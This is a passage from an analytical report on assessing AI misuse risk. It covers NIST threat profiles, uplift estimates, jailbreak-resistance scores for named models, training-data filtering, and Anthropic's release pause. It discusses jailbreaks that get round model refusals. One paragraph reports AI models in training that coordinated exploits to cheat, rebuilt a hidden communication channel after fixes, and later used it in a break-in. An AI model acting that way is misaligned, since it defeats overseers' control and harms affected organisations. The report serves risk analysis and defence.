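The same calculation can include safeguards. Suppose hospitals don't have the model, and its safeguards stop 80% of criminals from getting help with the server. The average chance of completing that step is 0.28, and the number of successful attacks falls from 180 to 84. NIST calls the risk that remains with safeguards in place "residual risk". If someone later publishes a way around the safeguards, so that they stop only half of the criminals, the number rises to 120. NIST therefore suggests leaving a margin of safety for what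 attackers may learn after release, with a larger margin for more severe or less certain risks.

### Many small additions

Marginal risk can look small at every release while the total grows. Suppose four successive models each raise an attacker's chance of taking control of the server by 0.1, from 0.2 to 0.6 overall. Each developer can truthfully report that its model adds 30 successful attacks a year compared with the one before, but together the four models have tripled the number of successful attacks.

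NIST's advice makes this possible because it counts existing models among the tools that attackers already have. Measuring against a fixed baseline, such as what criminals could do before 2023, would show the whole rise. But the fourth developer would then be blamed for help that criminals could have got from the third developer's model, even though keeping the fourth model private would prevent only 30 attacks. Comparing with existing tools is right for a decision about one release, but a government deciding how much to spend on hospital security needs the total.

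Marginal risk also depends on the order of release. If the third model were open-weight, nobody could withdraw it, and every later developer could treat its help as already available to criminals. The first developer to release weights therefore has the most to justify.

### How far each attacker still has to go

The table doesn't distinguish between criminal groups, but attackers start with very different resources. In the CSIS account from August 2026, an attacker climbs a ladder of resources towards a gate, and the question is how much closer a model brings a particular attacker to a particular harm. The gate's height represents how difficult the harm is to bring about, not how bad it would be.

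One of its examples is work reported in August 2026, in which researchers used AI models to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 and got 16 working viruses. This required expert researchers, specially trained models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. The models supply designs, which might be all that a well-equipped laboratory lacks, but a novice with the same models would still lack most of what the work requires.

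In a similar nuclear example, CSIS cites research by David Allison and Stephen Herzog, who argue that AI could help states that already have scientists, industry or civilian nuclear facilities. On this view, AI may be most useful to attackers who need the least additional help.

The ransom example can show why. Suppose an experienced group has a 0.8 chance at each of the three steps where the model doesn't help, and an inexperienced group has a 0.3 chance at each. The model raises both groups' chance of taking control of the server from 0.2 to 0.6. The experienced group's overall chance of success rises from about 10% to 31%, and the inexperienced group's from about 0.5% to 1.6%. The model triples both groups' chances, but the increase in percentage points is about 19 times as large for the experienced group. If that group were already good at the server step, the model would add much less.

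CSIS recommends that an evaluation of dangerous capabilities measure six things:

- the harmful outcome and the point at which it becomes feasible;
- the attacker and what they already have;
- the obstacle that the model removes or weakens;
- the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise;
- the human work and physical constraints that remain;
- whether the same capability could also strengthen defence.

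Most of this overlaps with NIST's profile and risk assessment. The item on defence is a useful addition, because without it an evaluator might stop at 180 attacks without considering how hospitals could reduce the number to 90. CSIS also recommends aiming safeguards at the specific barrier that AI is weakening. In the ransom example, that would mean making it harder to take control of the records server, perhaps by fixing its flaws faster or restricting the strongest models to vetted users.

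The ladder is a way of thinking and doesn't produce a number. CSIS wants tests that compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model. Researchers can recruit novices and experts but can't recruit a hostile state, so they will have to rely on judgement for the best-equipped attackers.

### Where the numbers come from

An assessment of a real model needs evidence for each number in the chain. NIST suggests starting with cheap automated tests, which can sometimes show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If the results are unclear or worrying, developers can move on to slower, more precise tests. They should try to get the best performance out of the model, using better prompts, extra software or further training, because an attacker may do the same.

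Testing one step can be enough to rule out a large effect. If a model can't help anyone take control of a server even in an easy test, it probably can't carry out a whole attack that includes that step. Success on one step shows much less, since the attacker may still fail at the others. Uplift trials can measure how much a model changes an attacker's success at a single step, and NIST's draft best practices for evaluating uplift may make their results easier to compare.

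A model can also change the number of attempts, which is harder to measure than the chance of success. If the model made ransom attacks so easy that twice as many groups tried them, the 90 successful attacks in the last column would become 180, even if each group's chance of success stayed the same. A trial with volunteers can't measure this increase, because the researchers decide how many people take part.

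SaferAI, the non-profit that tested GLM-5.2's refusals, published nine quantitative models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in December 2025. Each divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. Human experts, and language models standing in for experts, estimated these quantities for particular benchmark scores. SaferAI then ran simulations that drew values from across the range of estimates. The results indicated that AI makes attacks more effective, in ways that vary with the kind of attack.

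Such models make their assumptions visible, so a critic can dispute one number without rejecting the whole assessment. But linking a benchmark score to a real attack still depends largely on judgement. Simulations can show how much the experts disagree, but they can't correct a mistake that all the experts share.

Small errors also compound along a chain. Suppose the 2,000 attempts and the four chances in the first column could each be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. If all five errors went in the same direction, the true number of successful attacks could be as low as 8 or as high as 456, instead of 60. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel out. Assuming they also followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and each of the five ranges had a 90% chance of containing the true value, the 90% range for successful attacks would be roughly 24 to 149.

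The model's proportional effect is easier to estimate. If the model triples the chance of completing one step and changes nothing else, it triples the number of successful attacks, whatever the original number. An analyst could be fairly confident about the tripling without knowing whether it meant about 50 extra attacks a year or about 300. The proportional estimate may be enough to decide which of two models needs stronger safeguards, but a developer that wants to keep expected harm below a fixed limit needs the absolute number.

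Experts can also misjudge how often people succeed without a model. Before the laboratory trial, experts and forecasters expected nearly twice as many novices to succeed without one as did. An error of that size at one step of the ransom attack would nearly double the estimated number of successful attacks. NIST recommends comparing past risk assessments with actual outcomes. Over several releases, this could show whether a developer's estimates tend to be too high or too low.

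### Attackers who are hard to imitate

NIST acknowledges that this work is difficult. A developer may lack a real attacker's time, equipment or specialist knowledge, and a realistic test may be dangerous or unethical. For example, testing a ransom attack by locking a working hospital's records could harm patients.

Developers therefore use red teams, people who play the attacker in a controlled test. NIST suggests compensating for differences between a red team and real attackers by giving the team extra help, such as more access to the model or a task divided into manageable pieces. If a capable team still fails with this help, real attackers with fewer resources will probably fail too, but a success is harder to interpret because it may have depended on the help. NIST also warns against choosing people who have a reason to want the attack to fail, which could include the developer's staff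 shortly before a planned release.

Developers know what their models can do, but government agencies may have secret information about who is trying to build weapons. NIST suggests that agencies give developers suitable threat profiles for chemical and biological risks. This would make the profiles more realistic, but outsiders couldn't check any that rested on classified information.

### Attackers missing from the list

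A set of threat profiles covers only the attackers that someone has thought of. NIST asks developers to explain why they believe their list is adequate, but also acknowledges that people can use a general-purpose model in areas its developer never considered. Any missing profiles will make the risk estimates too low, and nobody can calculate by how much from the profiles on the list.

NIST's draft also leaves some cases out because it covers only foundation models with at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. NIST notes that people can misuse many smaller, specialised models too. The drug-discovery software that proposed 40,000 toxic molecules was one of these, so a company that applied the draft only to the models it covers might never have written a profile for it.

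The Hugging Face break-in shows a different sort of omission, because the attacker was a group of AI models. CSIS cites a timeline of earlier warning signs, in which models in training received impossible tasks by accident and used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat. OpenAI fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, but within days the models had recreated their communication channel, which they later used in the break-in. NIST's draft is about people who deliberately misuse a model, so it doesn't tell developers to write a profile in which the model is the attacker. Developers could add one, with an isolated test environment as the first barrier in the chain.

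Adding profiles doesn't help with harms that have no attacker. The sellers who use pricing software and the patients whose agents hold extra scan appointments aren't trying to hurt anyone, so a developer would have nobody to name in the first part of the profile. NIST says its draft doesn't address every important risk from foundation models, and refers readers to its *AI Risk Management Framework* for the others.

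### Threats and hazards

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that threat modelling is unsuited to measuring the hazards an AI system creates, meaning the conditions that can lead to harm, because it is a security method. The paper defines safety as preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and security as preventing the surroundings, often an adversary, from harming the system.

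Khlaaf also criticises the scoring methods that often go with threat modelling, such as DREAD, which scores threats on criteria such as how much damage they could do and how easy they are to exploit. She cites research that finds such scores subjective. These methods also rate vulnerabilities individually, so they can miss problems with the design of a whole system.

Her alternative starts from harm to others, including harm from a system that meets its specification. In one of her examples, a system requirement for a self-driving car might be that it moves into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that it must not cross into another lane if this would force a driver travelling at a legal speed to brake or swerve sharply. A car could meet the first requirement and still endanger other drivers.

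Khlaaf's objection is convincing for threat modelling in its original form, where the aim is to protect the hospital's network or the AI model. It applies less well to NIST's later threat profiles, which treat the model as a possible source of harm to the public. But those profiles still require a malicious person, so they leave out the self-driving car and the pricing software. Her criticism of subjective scores could apply equally to guesses about an attacker's chance of success.

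Khlaaf sees a place for threat modelling within a wider safety assessment, and notes that a threat can count as one type of hazard. For the hospital, such an assessment could start with the hazard that doctors can't see patients' records. One possible cause is an intruder with an AI model, which a threat profile can describe. Other causes, such as a faulty software update or a power cut, need no threat profile. The hospital can then compare the three causes and may find that one measure, such as keeping a separate copy of the records, protects patients against all of them. A similar assessment could list high prices as a hazard of pricing software without naming an attacker.

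This wider assessment is difficult for general-purpose models. Khlaaf argues that nobody can evaluate such a model for every conceivable task, and proposes assessing it separately for each intended use, within defined operating conditions. This would work well for the hospital chatbot. But for a coding model, an assessor might define the use as helping a company's programmers and never consider an intruder. Khlaaf also wants assessors to ask how a system could end up operating outside the conditions it was designed for. A threat profile can help them answer, because it describes someone trying to use the model outside those conditions.

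## Four ways to fit dual-use capability into a list of properties

An organisation could use its list of properties to cover failures and write separate threat profiles for attackers. But a hospital choosing an AI system may look only at the list, so it matters whether the list can represent dual-use capability. The main frameworks already mention misuse in a few places, and people have proposed several ways to cover it more fully.

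### Where the lists already mention misuse

NIST writes that resilience extends to "unexpected or adversarial use (or abuse or misuse) of the model or data", but defines it as withstanding such events and continuing to function. A model that works normally while an intruder uses it to write exploits meets that definition, so resilience does not capture this harm.

The European Commission's expert group made a similar point under resilience and security in 2019. In its pilot checklist, the group asks developers how far their system could be dual-use and whether they have taken suitable precautions, such as not publishing the research. These are the right questions, but the checklist has no way to score the answers. Not publishing is also a decision about release, which a test of the system would not measure.

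The EU's AI Act connects capability to risk more directly. According to its Recital 110, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and the model's reliability, fairness and security also influence them. The recital does not specify whether more reliability raises or lowers the risk. Recitals explain a law but don't impose duties by themselves.

NIST's profile for generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), goes into the most detail. It covers 12 risks and defines several of them by what a model makes easier. The entry on weapons concerns "eased access" to dangerous information, and the entry on information security includes "lowered barriers" for cyberattacks. These risks grow as models improve. The profile links each risk to characteristics from the original framework.

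| Risk | Characteristics NIST links to it |
|---|---|
| Information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Safe; explainable and interpretable |
| Information security, including help with cyberattacks | Safe; secure and resilient; valid and reliable; privacy-enhanced |
| False answers presented with confidence | Safe; valid and reliable; explainable and interpretable; fair |
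| Environmental impacts | Safe; accountable and transparent |

NIST does not link weapons information to validity and reliability, which fits the argument that these properties miss such harms. The link it draws to explainability is harder to understand. Researchers who can see how a model works might find dangerous knowledge inside it, but explaining how the model reached an answer would not make a working weapon less harmful.

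The information security entry covers both attacks that use a model and attacks on the model itself. Better reliability may help protect the model from attacks such as tampering with its training data, but it also makes the model more useful to an intruder. An organisation that followed the entry's link to reliability could count the same improvement as progress against both kinds of attack.

NIST lists "Safe" beside at least nine of the 12 risks, from weapons to carbon emissions, so it already reads the word broadly.

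### Reading "safe" to cover everyone affected

The simplest proposal is to make that broad reading official. NIST would not have to add a characteristic, because its definition of "safe" already refers to danger to life, health, property and the environment, no matter who is in danger. Developers would have to define realistic conditions of use, including use by intruders with paid accounts.

Taken literally, though, the definition would exclude every car and every capable general-purpose model, since each will sometimes endanger someone. Developers would have to decide how much danger is acceptable, which the word "safe" doesn't specify.

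A single safety rating could also hide a growing risk. Suppose a new model prevents 40 deaths a year from wrong doses but contributes to 10 deaths a year from attacks on hospitals. Overall it saves 30 lives a year, so a rating based on total deaths would improve, but the hospitals would still need to know about the attacks to strengthen their defences.

The main objection is therefore that "safe" can include dual-use capability without providing a way to measure it. Someone would still have to test what the model can do and estimate who might use it. The broad reading usefully makes developers responsible for this, but the numbers have to come from another method. This reading also leaves out harms such as a manipulated election, unless NIST adds to what "safe" protects.

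### Scoring resistance to misuse

Another proposal is to add resistance to misuse to the list and test it like any other property. FAR.AI, a research organisation, published a standard for this in July 2026. It measures how well a model's safeguards withstand a large sample of known jailbreaks, which are ways to get around its refusals. The tests cover chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, and cyberattacks.

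The standard focuses on "universal" jailbreaks, which succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one of these areas. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of the time with 1,000 jailbreaks chosen at random from their collection and 500 chosen with expert guidance.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided ones | Average cost of finding one at random |
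|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

These are large differences between models that an accuracy test might rate similarly. A better score also means that a model resists more jailbreaks and so gives attackers less help. Developers can improve their scores, since Timm and colleagues say a model can meet the standard using publicly described methods that competitors already use in their products.

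They present the standard as a minimum. A model that fails it has worse safeguards than the best in the industry, but a model that passes may still have insecure safeguards. The tests leave out potentially more powerful attacks that adapt to a model's replies.

The tests don't rule out universal jailbreaks, even within the collection they sampled. If the 1,000 random jailbreaks were a simple random sample, finding no universal ones would be compatible, at the 95% level, with up to 0.3% of the whole collection being universal. The collection allows more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3% would be more than 300,000. Experts also found none in 500 attempts, which makes such a high number less likely.

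Newer models don't always do better, either. Expert guidance produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology with Grok 4.3 and none with Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse.

The strongest objection is that attackers can choose their model. If four models are equally capable and two of them resist every attack, an intruder can use one of the others. The two developers with good safeguards deserve their scores, but the hospital may be no safer until the weakest of the four improves. Timm and colleagues raise the same worry about terrorists choosing among models. A resistance score also has to come with a count of legitimate requests refused, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get full marks.

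### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

A developer could instead try to ensure that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and list that absence as a property. It could filter dangerous material out of the training data, or try to remove dangerous knowledge after training, a method called unlearning. Either method could weaken the close link that Ren and colleagues found between general capability and hazardous knowledge.

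Filtering training data has had some encouraging results. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data without material relevant to biological threats. The models had no observed loss in unrelated abilities. When later trained on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such material, they resisted learning it far better than models with safeguards added after training. Anthropic reported a smaller effect the same year. Its filtering lowered a model's score on questions about weapons about a third of the way to the score expected from guessing, with no significant loss elsewhere.

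These models were small by current standards, so the results may not carry over to frontier models. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so an agent that can search the web may find the information its developer filtered out of the training data.

Filtering also removes harmless text. Suppose a developer has a million biology documents, of which 10,000 are dangerous. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous documents and 5% of the rest would remove 9,500 dangerous documents and 49,500 harmless ones, more than five harmless documents for each dangerous one. It would still leave 500 dangerous documents in place. If the harmless documents it removed were mostly about viruses, vaccine researchers would get a worse model.

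The main objection to leaving knowledge out of a model is that it hinders legitimate users more than a refusal does. A developer can turn off refusals for a virologist with the right credentials, but to provide knowledge the model never learned, it would have to train another model or supply the missing material separately.

Leaving out dangerous knowledge could weaken models much more in cybersecurity, because finding flaws draws on the ordinary programming skill that customers pay for. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography through advanced mathematics, and no filter could remove that skill without making the models worse at mathematics. Leaving knowledge out is most promising where the dangerous part is narrow and few people need it, as with some details of biological weapons.

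A model that fails a test may still have the capability, so a developer would also have to repeat the tests as people learn to get more out of the same model.

### Judging the surroundings instead of the model

All of these proposals score the model. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2024 AI Snake Oil essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, that this is usually a mistake, because a model lacks the context needed to judge whether a request is harmful.

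Their best example is phishing. An email that tells someone to open an attachment before an urgent deadline looks like an ordinary office email. Any harm comes from the attachment, which the attacker never shows the model. To refuse all phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write ordinary emails too. This kind of misuse doesn't bypass any safeguard, so a resistance score would not reflect it.

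Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about biology. Most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist would ask concern ordinary laboratory work, so guaranteeing that a model never helps one would mean making it refuse all bioengineering questions. They accept that safety work on models has some use, and that models should refuse some content whatever the context, such as sexual images of children. But they want the main defences to be where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, these are email scanners and blocklists of dangerous web addresses.

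NIST partly agrees in its draft guidance on misuse. In the invented ransom example, too, the number of successful attacks depended on whether hospitals used the model, which no score for the model could have shown.

Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal would also change the purpose of red teaming. A red team would assume that people can misuse the model, and would try to find out how far an attacker could get with it, so that defenders have time to prepare. They want outsiders to lead this work, because a developer that builds the strongest possible attack may have to admit that it is selling something dangerous, which gives it a reason not to search thoroughly.

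A short reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts several of their points but objects to ruling out either approach in general. It argues that the best place to intervene is sometimes the model and sometimes the system or the setting around it.

The more serious difficulty is that nobody can judge society's defences without knowing what models can do. Narayanan and Kapoor cited an assessment that open models added little risk in the automated search for security flaws. That may have been right in 2024, but by October 2026 an open-weight model could turn Firefox fixes into exploits before the fixes reached users. An assessment of society's defences therefore has to include tests of new models.

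Defence also costs money, and the people who pay are often not those who profit from the model. A hospital, for example, may have to cancel something else to afford better email scanning. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this problem and think developers should bear some of the cost, but they see no legal way to make developers do so.

Kapoor returned to the subject with Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), which calls societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They describe AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, so their argument doesn't depend on models staying weak, although faster progress leaves less time to build resilience.

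### Three test cases

The table shows how these proposals differ by applying each to the same three situations: a developer publishes a model's weights, gives access only to users it has vetted, or receives the same request for an exploit from a hospital's security tester and from an intruder.

| Proposal | Downloadable weights | Vetted users only | Same request from a tester and an intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
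| Read "safe" broadly | Covers harm by anyone who downloads the model | Model may be safe for this group but not for everyone | Safe to answer one and not the other |
| Score resistance to misuse | Score means little once users can retrain the model | A low score may be acceptable | Evaluator must choose one right answer for both |
| Leave the capability out | Still helps after release, if retraining can't restore it | Takes the capability from people who were meant to have it | Neither gets an exploit |
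| Judge the surroundings | Hospitals must rely on their own defences | Vetting counts as one of the defences | Both may get it, and the hospital tries to stop the attack |

The case for leaving dual-use knowledge out of a model is strongest when its weights can be downloaded. An attacker can train away the model's refusals, but teaching it knowledge it never had would be much harder, at least if the results of O'Brien and colleagues hold for larger models.

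Open-weight models are an awkward case for Narayanan and Kapoor, who suggest that open and closed releases may not differ much if safety mostly depends on a model's surroundings. But they also point out that the developer of a closed model can monitor what people ask and identify malicious users afterwards. A developer who publishes the weights gives up that defence, which could be a large loss because Narayanan and Kapoor expect monitoring to work better than making the model itself safe.

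Vetting has the opposite effect on the proposals. The idea has been around for years. CSER, a research centre on existential risk at Cambridge University, advised the EU's expert group that a central provider could let customers use a capability without giving them the system itself. The provider could limit how fast they used it and prevent some large-scale harmful applications, while keeping the capability widely available.

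Suppose 10,000 people apply for access to a model that is good at finding software flaws, and 20 of them are criminals. If vetting rejects 95% of the criminals and 10% of everyone else, one criminal and 8,982 legitimate users get in. Approved users, such as a hospital's security testers, could then have a version that rarely refuses requests. That version would do badly on a test of misuse resistance, even though the risk might be small. A resistance score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who can use the model.

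The 998 legitimate applicants whom vetting rejects may be the ones who need help most. A large bank can easily prove it has a security team, but a small clinic may have one part-time technician with no formal qualifications. An intruder could also avoid vetting by stealing an approved user's login.

The hardest case is a request that defenders and attackers would both make. Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use* points out that defenders regularly need techniques that attackers could also use. If a defender and an attacker send identically worded requests, a better filter can't tell them apart.

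A provider can learn more from an account's history than from a single request. Suppose one user in 1,000 is an attacker, and an attacker is three times as likely as a legitimate user to make a certain kind of request. After one such request, the chance that the user is an attacker is 0.3%. If each request counts as independent evidence, the chance rises to about 20% after five requests and about 98% after ten.

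Requests from one account are rarely independent. A tester who asks for one exploit will probably ask for more, so the true figures would rise more slowly. The attacker may also get what they need before the tenth request, or spread the requests over ten accounts. Even so, the calculation supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that reviewing accounts is easier than judging single requests.

Anthropic's September 2026 report includes a real request of this kind. According to Ortutay, Anthropic's systems blocked a grant application for research on how well the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spreads and escapes the immune system. A scientist preparing for an outbreak could want help with much the same text. A broad reading of "safe" requires the company to consider people the virus might infect, but it doesn't help the company decide which scientist to believe.

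### Two lists in one document

The proposals are compatible, so an organisation could use parts of several. The University of California, Berkeley's *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* is the most developed attempt to combine them. Barrett and his co-authors built it on NIST's four tasks of governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk, so an organisation that already follows NIST can add it without starting again.

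They keep dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons, apart from the trustworthiness characteristics. The capabilities come under mapping, where developers identify what could go badly wrong, and the characteristics come under measuring. Mapping also covers loss of control and failures such as many systems breaking down in the same way at once.

The developer uses both lists when deciding whether to go ahead with training or release. Before that, it sets limits on the risk it will accept, uses red teams to look for dangerous capabilities, and tracks important risks, even those nobody can measure yet. If the risk is too high, the developer can restrict access, release the model in stages or stop. The Berkeley profile quotes the recommendation in NIST's framework that development and deployment cease safely where catastrophic risks are present, until the organisation can manage them.

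If resistance to misuse is a limit rather than another score in the list, high scores elsewhere can't make up for weak safeguards. Suppose a model scores 85 out of 100 on each of NIST's seven characteristics and 50 on resistance to misuse, for an average of 80.6. An update raises the seven scores to 90 and lowers resistance to 20. The average rises to 81.3, even though the safeguards are much worse. The update would have failed if the developer had set a minimum of 50 for resistance. NIST doesn't tell anyone to average its characteristics, but people comparing products may do so.

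Measuring resistance alone would not be enough for such a limit, because the minimum resistance should depend on what the model can do. The Berkeley profile requires developers to look for capabilities as well as test properties, so it can represent dual-use capability better than NIST's original list does.

The weakness is that developers set their own limits. Two companies could follow the same document, find the same capability and make opposite decisions because one tolerates more risk. The document makes it easier to see what each decided, provided they publish their reasons, but it doesn't protect the hospital from the less careful company.

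### Anthropic's release pause

Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in November 2026 after finding that their capability had outgrown its safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed the pause on November 30, and it has pushed back some launches. The pause is to last until the company improves its misuse classifiers, programs that screen what people ask a model and how it answers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

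This pause is separate from another delay that he announced the same day. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. The release pause affects existing models that are already capable enough to worry the company.

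On a broad reading of "safe", Anthropic judged that the models were not safe enough for general release. They might still be safe for a small group of vetted users, or for staff under close monitoring. This reading describes the decision reasonably well, but it leaves open what would have to change before the pause could end.

A resistance score comes closest to Anthropic's own explanation. It also fits the view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. On this interpretation, the pause ends when the classifiers are good enough.

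The required standard rises with capability, as in the toy model of the ten-step project, where a more reliable AI model needed a much stronger safeguard to keep the risk the same. Classifiers can therefore fall below the standard without getting worse. Amodei doesn't give a figure for the standard in the passage that CyberScoop quotes, so outsiders can't use the passage to check when Anthropic has met the standard.

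FAR.AI's July results support the idea of a rising standard. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5, yet by November Anthropic thought its classifiers were not ready for its newest models. The two findings don't conflict, because the models and tests were different, but they suggest that passing a minimum standard may be far from sufficient for a more capable model.

Anthropic's decision to work on the classifiers implies that it expects to release models that still have dangerous capabilities, and to rely on safeguards to control who benefits from them. If models had to lack dangerous capabilities before release, better classifiers would make no difference, and Anthropic would have to remove the capabilities or keep the models from general release indefinitely.

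If we judge the pause by its surroundings, its value depends on what other people do with the time. The best open-weight models are only months behind in cybersecurity, so intruders may soon get similar help from them. A pause of a few months would still help if hospitals used it to fix their software. But they may need the strongest models to find the flaws, and a pause on general release keeps those models from most hospitals as well as from intruders. Anthropic could reduce this problem by continuing to give defenders early access, as it has through Project Glasswing, though a small clinic is less likely to get it than a company that makes a browser.

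Anthropic also decided for itself that its classifiers were inadequate, and it will decide when they are good enough. According to CyberScoop, it has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture employee-like access to its models. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's worry that developers have little reason to look for the worst a model can do. The evaluators can tell Anthropic that a model is too dangerous to release, but they can't stop another company from releasing a similar one.
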